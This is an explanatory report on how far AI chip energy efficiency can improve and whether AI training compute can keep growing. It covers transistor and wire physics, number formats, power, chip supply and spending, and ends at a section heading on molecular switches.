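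The transistors would have to improve too. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues calculated from quantum mechanics that the gate of a current gate-all-around transistor has a capacitance of about 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads, and that each switch takes 30 to 50 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The midpoint of Ho and colleagues' range is about 230 times lower. Reaching it would require both a lower voltage and a gate capacitance about 22 times smaller. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 kT per switch, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is more than twice the midpoint but well inside the range, so the two groups largely agree about the physics. Neither group shows how to manufacture a transistor that comes near the limit.

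### Does a 16-bit operation cost sixteen times as much?

The work a simple multiplier does grows quadratically with the number of bits, because it multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other. This takes 16 elementary products for 4-bit numbers and 256 for 16-bit numbers. If chips followed this rule, they could perform 16 times as many FP4 operations as FP16 operations with the same power.

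Current chips gain much less than 16-fold from using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Rubin performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit formats and 35 × 10¹⁵ in FP4, a ratio of just under 9. AMD lists its MI455X, launched in July 2026, at 5 × 10¹⁵ and 40.3 × 10¹⁵, a ratio of 8. For the older MI355X the ratio is only 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. These ratios are an imperfect test, because designers decide how much of the chip to devote to each format and manufacturers do not publish the power each one uses. But there is good reason to expect a ratio below 16, because a 16-bit number has four times as many bits as a 4-bit number, so moving it takes only four times as much energy.

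The assumption may make the remaining improvement look too small. If an FP16 operation at the ceiling takes 8 times the energy of an FP4 one, the H100 could improve about 410-fold. The error about voltage is similar in size but makes the improvement look too large.

### How close are the chips of 2026?

Comparing new chips directly in FP4 avoids the scaling assumption. The main difficulty is that manufacturers increasingly don't disclose power. NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin omit it. AMD has not disclosed it for the MI455X, though ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* suggests that it is above 2,000 watts. Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives a limit of 750 watts for the company's own chip. Heise's *Microsoft Azure* gives speeds for that chip and Google's TPU v7, along with an estimated power of 1,000 watts for the TPU.

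The table uses peak speeds and leaves out the higher figures that manufacturers quote for data containing many zeros, which the chip can skip.

| Chip | Power (watts) | 16-bit operations per joule | Factor left, 16-bit | FP4 operations per joule | Factor left, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 | None | None |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2,300, reported | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310 |
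| AMD MI455X | 2,000 or more | 2.5 × 10¹² at most | 120 or more | 2.0 × 10¹³ at most | 230 or more |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 350 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000, estimated | 2.3 × 10¹² | 130 | Not listed | Not listed |

Rubin's earlier power rating was 1,800 watts. If the published speeds belong to that version, the remaining factors are about 130 and 240. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin chips and performs 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. That is 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule, close to the table's figure for one chip. But 40,000 chips at 2,300 watts would use 92 megawatts, leaving only 8 for other processors, networking and cooling. Either the chips usually draw less than their rating or the site figures are optimistic.

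Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, does about twice as much work per watt as the TPU v7, according to ServeTheHome's report from the Hot Chips conference. Part of that gain comes from using a 4-bit number format (FP4) where the older chip used larger formats, so the gap to silicon's efficiency limit has shrunk by less than half.

Since the H100 came out in 2022, efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic has risen by only 20 to 80 percent. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin is about 2.7 times as efficient as the H100. The largest gain came from changing number formats. Moving from FP16 on an H100 to FP4 on Rubin gives about ten times as many operations per joule, if the AI model still works well with the less precise numbers. Developers can't repeat that step many times because only four bits are left to remove.

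### When would improvement run out?

A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics chips. At that rate, chips would reach the ceiling in 2044, about 21 years after 2023. Raising or lowering the ceiling by one standard deviation moves this date later or earlier by about six years.

Estimates of more recent trends differ, partly because they cover different chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of the leading AI chips doubles every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives an improvement of roughly 40 percent a year. In a broader analysis of machine-learning chips, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 3.0 years.

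| Starting point | Factor left | Doubling every 2 years | Every 2.7 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in 2023, FP16 | 207 | 2038 | 2044 | 2046 |
| Rubin in 2026, 16-bit | 170 | 2041 | 2046 | 2048 |
| Rubin in 2026, FP4 | 310 | 2043 | 2048 | 2051 |

These dates assume that the trend continues unchanged until chips reach the ceiling. Progress is more likely to slow before then, as it has in 16-bit arithmetic, in which case chips would get there later or never.

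The industry's own roadmap is much less hopeful about transistors and wires. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), as Ho and colleagues relay it, has the distance between gates falling only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The supply voltage falls to 0.6 volts, and wire capacitance does not improve at all. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the energy of charging one wire would then fall by a factor of:

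(48 ÷ 38) × (0.7 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 1.7

Nearly all of a 200-fold gain would have to come from somewhere else, such as circuits that need fewer switches and wires for each operation. imec, a Belgian chip research centre, has published a roadmap of further chip generations into the mid-2030s, in which manufacturers stack n-type and p-type transistors on top of each other. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area and can shorten some wires, but it does not lower the voltage.

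According to Mamaluy and colleagues, the US Department of Energy has set a far more ambitious target of making microelectronics 100 times as efficient within ten years and 1,000 times as efficient within twenty. The ten-year goal requires efficiency to double every 18 months. The twenty-year goal exceeds Ho and colleagues' central estimate for CMOS but is within their range. Both are goals for research that may include new kinds of device, so they are little evidence of how much conventional chips will improve.

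The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour cost another $3,000. If chips became almost free, electricity would be nearly the whole cost. At the same electricity price, the electricity for 10³¹ FP4 operations would cost about $18 billion on Rubin and about $60 million at the ceiling.

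### A floor of 100 femtojoules?

Some engineers think silicon has nearly finished improving. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, write that the best systems are approaching a CMOS floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation. But one of the two sources they cite for this figure, Ho and colleagues, gives an efficiency ceiling that implies about 3.4 femtojoules for an FP16 operation and 0.21 for an FP4 operation, roughly 30 and 470 times less.

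The 100 femtojoules looks more like the energy used by arithmetic on present-day transistors, which is about 150 femtojoules for an FP16 operation. Mamaluy and colleagues find that a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, takes at least 100 femtojoules in digital logic, even for 8-bit numbers. At around 0.04 femtojoules per switch, 100 femtojoules is enough for 2,500 switches, and Mamaluy and colleagues say the operation involves thousands. The floor therefore holds if the energy per switch doesn't fall. Ho and colleagues ask how far it could fall.

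The limit of 100 femtojoules per operation is already wrong for CMOS arithmetic in general. Rubin's peak FP4 speed corresponds to about 66 femtojoules per operation for the entire chip, including its memory. Katti and colleagues' own comparison of processors lists Loihi 2, a digital chip from Intel, at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 femtojoules per operation. The minimum energy depends on the size of the numbers, so any limit has to specify it. For 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, 100 femtojoules could still be close to the practical minimum if transistors improve no faster than the IRDS expects.

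Mamaluy and colleagues put the energy use of complete systems much higher, at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. NVIDIA's figures for a Rubin data centre imply about 0.6 picojoules per operation in 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the difference is probably because NVIDIA's figures assume peak speed, while the higher estimate reflects what older chips achieve on real programs, where much of the arithmetic hardware is idle until data arrives.

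### Must wires waste so much energy?

Jacob Cannell, who had written at length about the efficiency of the brain, argued that wires have to lose about as much energy as they do today. If so, better transistors would bring only a modest gain. He modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit from one to the next. Each step uses energy on the scale of the Landauer limit, so the wire loses at least roughly kT per bit for every nanometre. Today's wires are not far above that minimum. At 0.7 volts and 2 picofarads per centimetre, a wire that carries random bits loses about 6 kT per bit for every nanometre.

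Steven Byrnes, a physicist, replied that sending a bit has no minimum energy per unit of distance. When the voltage at one end of a short, 100-micrometre wire on a chip rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. No part of the wire copies the bit from its neighbour, so the Landauer argument doesn't apply to each nanometre.

Byrnes attributes the waste to a mismatch of voltages. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the electrical noise in a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both transistors and wires. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about 500,000 times as much energy as they need just to carry the signal.

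Byrnes described several ways to close the gap. A tiny converter beside each gate could raise the voltage as the signal arrives, perhaps using two blocks of a material that deforms under a voltage and produces a voltage when squeezed. Alternatively, the chip could use a switch that responds to a few millivolts, such as a microscopic lever that carries hundreds of electrons' worth of charge. With that much charge, even a small voltage exerts a force well above thermal noise. He thought the physics was sound but did not expect commercial chips to use these ideas soon.

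Cannell answered that he had meant "fundamental" in a narrower sense. He agreed that light can carry a signal over a long distance far more efficiently, but said his limit concerned the trade-off between size, speed and energy in very small components that lose their signal energy as heat. As evidence, he said that the lowest energy nerve fibres use per bit per nanometre is close to that of copper wires, although evolution and engineers had worked with entirely different materials. Byrnes had called it a coincidence that Cannell's supposed limit came out close to the losses in actual chips. Another participant traced the tile model to papers on the most densely packed circuits possible, which used it as a shortcut for estimating what it takes to send one switch's output to several others.

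Byrnes has the better argument about the physics, since the standard equations for wires explain the losses without any minimum energy loss per nanometre. But his ways around the limit all require components that no factory makes in quantity. The dispute mainly affects the optimistic half of Ho and colleagues' range, where the energy needed to charge and discharge a wire runs from about 1 kT per nanometre at the midpoint down to about 0.05 kT at the most efficient end. If Cannell's limit were firm, the values below the midpoint would be impossible.

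### Computing inside the memory

Cannell expected conventional AI chips to be the next to stop improving, because gains in energy efficiency would end, and designs closer to the brain to keep improving. Engineers can make many of these designs largely from silicon. They are attractive mainly because they avoid moving every number between memory and the arithmetic units.

Most of the computation in an AI model is multiplying a list of numbers by a large grid of stored numbers. An analogue chip can do this with a grid of wires that has an adjustable resistor at every crossing. Each resistor's conductance (how easily it lets current through) represents a stored number, and the voltages on the rows represent the list. The current through each resistor equals voltage times conductance, so it represents the product of the two numbers. Currents that flow into the same column add up automatically.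 The chip therefore does the arithmetic inside the memory, without moving the stored numbers.

IBM's research chip HERMES works this way. It stores numbers in a material that heat switches between a crystalline and a glassy state with very different resistances. In Katti and colleagues' comparison, it performs 9.76 trillion operations per joule at low precision and 2.48 trillion at higher precision. They list the H100 at 5.65 trillion, but that figure counts skipped multiplications by zero. Without them it is about 2.8 trillion, which makes HERMES about 3.5 times as efficient as the H100 at low precision and slightly less efficient at higher precision. IBM made HERMES with an older 14-nanometre process, so the design has room to improve. Digital chips have also improved, and Rubin's peak FP4 efficiency is higher than that of HERMES at either precision.

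The resistors vary from one to the next and drift over time, which adds errors that a digital circuit would not make. The chip must also convert digital inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into digital numbers. Developers usually train the AI model on ordinary chips and then copy it to the resistor chip. Katti and colleagues do not expect such processors to work alongside NVIDIA's chips in data centres in the near term, and see robots and sensors as a more natural use.

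A second approach uses fewer components. Mamaluy and colleagues discuss an analogue cell with two transistors and a capacitor that could replace the thousands of switching events in a digital multiply-accumulate with a handful of charge transfers. They aim for 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for ordinary digital FP4 arithmetic is below this whole range. Analogue circuits may therefore offer large gains from existing transistors sooner, but their advantage is less clear if digital transistors ever approach their limits.

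*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) proposes relaxing the rules of digital design more broadly. Conventional circuits use energy to make every component give the same output each time, retain no trace of earlier signals, pass signals in one direction and keep to a common clock. Some tasks do not need all of these properties. For example, a program that draws random samples can use electrical noise, so its chip could run at voltages too low for reliable logic.

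Such chips speed up only the steps that suit them. If those steps take up a fraction x of a program's running time, the whole program can become at most 1/(1 − x) times faster. Aifer and colleagues note that a similar limit applies to energy. A device that eliminated 90 percent of a program's energy use would make the program ten times as efficient. To make it 207 times as efficient, the device would have to take over more than 99.5 percent of the energy use, including most of the energy now used to move data.

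## Can computing keep growing by adding chips?

Training AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the modern AI boom in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in early 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. Computing per run rose about a billionfold in 13 years, far more than chips improved. Developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer.

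Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, the largest of their time.

### Where the growth came from

A developer can put more operations into a training run by using more chips, using faster chips, or training for longer. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each of these has grown since 2018.

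| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 27% |

The factors multiply, so each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. Together the factors give 3.6-fold growth a year, a little less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. Developers may also have got chips to run closer to their peak speed, but only 22 models had figures for this.

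The same growth in computing can also be divided into growth in spending, which pays for both the chips and the time, and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in computing, with spending responsible for about three quarters of it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that costs had grown more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would still make spending responsible for about 60 percent of the growth.

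Chips have become faster through smaller transistors, circuits specialised for AI and less precise numbers. Comparing two NVIDIA chips shows roughly how much each contributed. The V100 of 2017 has 21 billion transistors and performs 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on the same area of silicon and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 times as many as the V100.

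| Change from V100 to H100 | Factor |
|---|---|
| More transistors | 3.8 |
| Faster clock | 1.2 |
| More arithmetic per transistor | 1.75 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2 |

More and faster transistors account for a little over half of this gain. If the same holds for AI chips generally, transistors supplied about 15 percent of the growth in training computing since 2018. That share may be too high, because the V100 already had special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, which made it eight times as fast as its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Counting that speedup too lowers the transistors' share to about 8 percent.

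Specialised circuits can also make a supercomputer much faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. The two score about the same on the standard supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit numbers, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no chips built for it.

### From Summit to Colossus

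Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers, each on a single campus. Each year from 2019 to 2025, the speed of the leading machines in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing 1.6-fold. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, power 2.0-fold, and operations per joule only 1.34-fold.

The performance of company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.0-fold in each machine's fastest common number format. Lower precision therefore seems to have contributed about a tenth of the growth.

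The record holders at either end of the period were Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and xAI's Colossus.

| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57 |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7 |
| Power (megawatts) | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 200 million | 7 billion | 35 |

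Colossus's chips are eight times as fast as Summit's, but each one, together with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws about 1,500 watts instead of 470. Colossus therefore performs only 2.5 times as many operations per joule. Part of the apparent improvement in chips comes from using more power. Some also comes from using more silicon, since each of NVIDIA's newest chips is two large pieces of silicon joined in one package.

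The cost ratio is less certain than the others. Pilz and colleagues think nine in ten of their cost estimates are within a factor of three, and governments often get larger discounts than companies.

### An early case for building bigger

In the early 2020s, when few companies could afford a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, some forecasters argued that models could still grow much larger. Transistor density had doubled about every two and a half years for half a century, despite many announcements that this was about to end. The industry's roadmap seemed to allow about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, twenty times the density of then-current graphics chips. Beyond that, chipmakers could stack layers and replace DRAM, the standard computer memory, with something denser.

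The same forecasters pointed out that AI suits very large machines. Each layer of a neural network works on the output of the layer before it. A designer can give each layer its own block of chips and place the blocks side by side, so most data travels only to the next block. On this view, no physical limit would prevent a developer with $10 billion from building a machine out of 100,000 silicon wafers.

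They were right about spending. Colossus cost close to $10 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. Their hopes for transistor density look wrong. The H100 has about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, and TSMC's 2-nanometre process is at most 20 percent denser than the one before it. They were half right about memory. They saw that DRAM was a more urgent problem than transistors, but AI chips still use DRAM.

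Twice as many transistors at a lower voltage and a slower clock can do more work with the same energy, because manufacturers run their fastest chips well past the most efficient point. This was the reply to critics who said that power, not the number of transistors, already limited graphics chips, so denser chips would only add transistors that had to stay switched off ("dark silicon"). Buyers can therefore use less power for the same work by paying for more silicon and running it slowly.

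One of the critics gave a 65 percent chance that operations per joule would rise tenfold by 2028, and later expected about a factor of two to come from better transistors and a factor of five from low-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA's Rubin has already exceeded a tenfold gain. If the A100, then the leading chip, draws 250 watts, as the critic assumed, Rubin performs about 12 times as many operations per joule in FP4 as the A100 did in 16-bit arithmetic. When both chips use 16-bit arithmetic, the gain is only about 1.4-fold.

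### Training runs can't get much longer

Longer runs supplied a third of the growth, and this source is close to running out. A developer that starts a run later can use better algorithms and better chips. Suppose that each year's delay makes a day of training g times as productive. A run that starts in s years and ends in T years then achieves an amount of training proportional to:

gˢ × (T − s)

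This is greatest when the run lasts:

T − s = 1 / ln g years

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give a g of about 4.05, which makes the best length for a training run about 8.6 months. Anyone planning a longer run would do better to start later. The length of runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend it would reach 8.6 months in about May 2027, though that date could be off by two years either way.

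If nothing replaces this source, fivefold growth a year falls to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up for it by putting a larger share of their chips into one run. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, though companies also need machines for experiments and for serving customers. The leading AI developers could also take a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of AI computing in 2025. But both options would help only temporarily, because neither share can keep rising forever.

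### A forecast for 2030, two years on

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips.

Training compute has so far grown about fourfold a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the start of 2030, growth must average 3.8-fold a year from July 2025, or threefold to reach it by the end of 2030.

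Individual sites have grown faster than expected. According to the study, campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were possible by 2030, and Pilz and colleagues knew of none above 1 gigawatt in early 2025. New Carlisle has since reached about 1.1 gigawatts. By November 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about twice what Pilz and colleagues' trend gives for that month. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may use different number formats to define an H100-equivalent. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

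The study also calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. For one developer with a fifth of the world's supply to have that many, the world would need about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold more than 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 10 million of those were new that year. If annual sales keep growing at the current rate of 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers will add 25 million in 2026 and more than 60 million in 2027, and the total will reach 100 million around the end of 2027.

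The computing power of newly sold chips may not keep growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI reports that growth was about sixfold in 2023 and has been 2.5-fold since. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in quantity.

Two of the study's four limits don't depend on how many chips developers can buy. First, developers might run short of training data, which the study estimated would allow runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. Second, each training step has to wait for the one before it, so adding chips can shorten a run only so far. The study put this second limit at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more.

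### Packaging, memory and factories

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of DRAM chips beside it, called high-bandwidth memory. An additional manufacturing step, advanced packaging, connects them with very dense wiring. In 2024, packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips more than the printing of transistors did.

TSMC was raising its output of packaged wafers from about 15,000 a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month at the end of 2024, and planned to increase it by 60 percent a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly everything they could produce until 2026. They were increasing output partly by converting production lines from ordinary memory, but the number of those lines is limited.

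DRAM is also harder to shrink than logic. Each cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, and the charge must be large enough to detect at the far end of a wire. As cells became narrower, manufacturers had to make the capacitors taller to hold the same charge. The capacitors are now so tall and thin that adding memory increasingly requires more layers and more wafers.

The study projected that the number of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year despite these limits. The total computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year. If each year's chips were 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as the last, the number of chips grew by 60 to 80 percent a year, which is within the projected range. Supply can also jump within a single quarter. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, and the combined computing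 power of the TPUs shipped doubled.

Chip factories set a slower limit. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected for 2024 needed only about 5 percent of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity, so NVIDIA could grow by outbidding phone and laptop makers for capacity. But TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by only 8 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. If the number of AI chips grows by 60 percent a year and capacity by 8 percent, the AI share rises from 5 percent to 100 percent in under eight years, and sooner if each chip uses more silicon. After that, the number of AI chips can grow only as fast as factory capacity. According to the study, a 50 percent annual rise in TSMC's investment could lift capacity growth to 27 percent, far below the growth that AI developers are used to.

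### Does power run out first?

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main obstacle. If the trends they report continue, the leading machine of 2030 will contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. Grand Coulee, the largest power station in the United States, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts, and no existing factory uses as much as 9 gigawatts.

Supplying the power is difficult more because of the time it takes than because of the cost. An H100 with its share of networking, cooling and other equipment needs about 1,700 watts. Building that much gas power capacity costs $1,500 to $4,000, and fuel and other running costs add about $2,000, compared with about $30,000 for the chip itself. Power becomes a larger share of the cost as chips improve, because performance per dollar rises faster than performance per watt. The study projected that power would cost about 40 percent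 as much as the chips by 2030, up from at most 20 percent.

Developers can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but in 2024 new American power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection. A new transmission line took about ten years, and a large transformer could take two years to arrive. But Epoch AI now finds that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, which suggests that they are avoiding the longest queues by choosing suitable sites or using their own generators. Avoiding these queues will become harder as the best sites fill up.

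Companies can also divide one training run among several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. Each site processes part of a batch of training data, and then all the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model. In an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre-optic cable linking data centres across the United States, a signal would take about 55 milliseconds to go around, and each exchange would take about 110 milliseconds. That allows up to 240 million exchanges in 300 days. With batches as large as GPT-4 is thought to have used, this is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, hundreds of times the study's forecast for 2030.

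The amount of data is the harder part. Each exchange of data for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds through one of the best network switches of 2024. But companies can install many switches in parallel, which, according to the study, is much easier than finding the power.

It is unclear whether AI's total power use has risen faster than the study projected. The study projected that American AI data centres would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, which implies about 6.5 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later used a lower figure, 5 gigawatts, in one projection. But it has also calculated that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, which puts the American figure at about 15 if half of them are in the United States. This calculation counts every chip at its full rated power, including any not yet installed.

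### Or does the money?

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, the companies as a group must borrow, run down their savings, sell shares or earn more to pay for new data centres.

AI developers' spending on computing is growing even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about $40 billion a year. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in three years, roughly a twelfth of the American economy. One company will almost certainly not spend that much so soon, so this growth has to slow within a few years even if nothing goes wrong.

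Growth may not stop early, because customers want more computing than they can get. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If customers will pay for that capacity, the revenue can finance more chips. Otherwise, data centres won't earn back what investors spent on them, and spending could fall sharply.

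Computing would still grow if spending stopped rising. At the current rate, a fixed budget buys about 49 percent more performance each year, and ten times as much after six years. But growth of 1.5-fold a year is much slower than fivefold, and all of it would depend on better or cheaper chips.

### One percent of the world's electricity

The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3,400 gigawatts, so one percent is about 34 gigawatts. At the H100's efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, that is enough power for about 5 × 10²² operations per second. At Ho and colleagues' ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, it would be enough for about 10²⁵.

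The table converts these to brain-equivalents, at 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, and then adjusts for two overheads. Cooling, networking and other equipment raise the power per H100 from 700 to 1,700 watts, and chips in training achieve only about 40 percent of their peak speed.

| 34 gigawatts | H100 | Estimated silicon ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 operations per second | 5 × 10²² | 10²⁵ |
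| Brain-equivalents | 50 million | 10 billion |
| After power for other equipment | 20 million | 4 billion |
| At 40 percent of peak speed | 8 million | 1.6 billion |

The right-hand column is much less certain than the left. Its figures assume that memory and networks become as efficient as arithmetic. If fetching data took as much energy as it does today, memory and networks would use nearly all the power. A brain-equivalent also measures only the rate of arithmetic, not memory or software.

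The left-hand column roughly describes the present. The AI chips sold as of 2025 would need 30 gigawatts, nearly one percent of the world's electricity. That would power about 18 million H100s at 1,700 watts each, close to the 15 million or more H100-equivalents sold by then.

The chips cost far more than the electricity to run them for a year. Twenty million H100s cost about $600 billion, and a year's electricity for them costs about $26 billion at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price American data centres paid in 2024.

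Together they would perform about 8 × 10²¹ useful operations per second. A training run of 10³¹ FLOP, at the low end of Cotra's median estimates, would take them about 40 years. If better algorithms have cut the requirement to 10²⁸ FLOP, the run would take two weeks.

More efficient chips would delay a shortage of power, but not by much at the current pace. Suppose AI's computing grows 2.5-fold a year from a base of 30 gigawatts, and AI can use at most a tenth of the electricity the world now generates. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, AI would reach that limit in a little over two and a half years. If efficiency kept improving 1.34-fold a year, it would take nearly four years. Even the full 207-fold improvement between the H100 and the ceiling would offset only about six years of 2.5-fold annual growth.

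## Would molecular devices escape silicon's limits?

Single molecules are much smaller than transistors, but silicon chips already hold more transistors than they can run at once without overheating. A smaller switch is therefore useful mainly if it also gives off less heat. Four researchers from Intel and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research body, calculated how much any successor to the transistor could gain. Their paper, *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues, 2003), concluded that other devices that compute by moving electrons "may not go much beyond" the best CMOS can achieve.

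### The smallest electronic switch

Zhirnov and colleagues modelled a switch as one electron that can sit in either of two wells separated by an energy barrier. The electron represents a 0 in one well and a 1 in the other. They set the barrier at the Landauer limit, E = kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the extreme case in which heat carries the electron across the barrier half the time. They also assumed that the switch turns this energy into heat whenever it changes state.

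Quantum mechanics then limits the size. The more definite an electron's position is, the less definite its momentum, and the product of the two uncertainties is at least about ħ, the reduced Planck constant. An electron of mass m and energy E has a momentum of √(2mE). If that is also the uncertainty in its momentum, the wells must be at least this far apart:

x = ħ / √(2mE) ≈ 1.5 nanometres

A similar relation between energy and time gives the fastest possible switching:

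t = ħ / E ≈ 0.04 picoseconds

A square centimetre has room for 1/x², or about 4.7 × 10¹³, of these switches. If they all change state as fast as they can, they give off:

4.7 × 10¹³ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ÷ 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ s ≈ 3.7 million watts per square centimetre

The surface of the Sun gives off about 6,000 watts per square centimetre. Zhirnov wrote in his slides, *Nanoelectronic Scaling Tradeoffs*, that "the circuit would vaporize when it is turned on!" He uses another form of the energy-time relation there and gets a switching time of 0.12 picoseconds, but even at that speed the heat would exceed a million watts per square centimetre. In the best experiment that Zhirnov and colleagues cite, water flowing through tiny channels in silicon removed 790 watts of heat per square centimetre. They took several hundred as the practical limit for cooling, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the packed switches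 would produce.

Making the switch even smaller raises the energy it needs, because electrons tunnel through a thin barrier. For a barrier of width a, the minimum becomes:

E ≈ kT ln 2 + ħ²(ln 2)² / (8ma²)

The extra term adds about a quarter at 1 nanometre and doubles the total at half a nanometre. It doesn't depend on temperature, so cooling can't remove it. Cooling does reduce the kT ln 2 term, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as cooling saves. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that runs at −269 degrees Celsius and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows. The Landauer limit is about 72 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator would multiply the total energy use by 72.

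### Why smaller switches might not compute more

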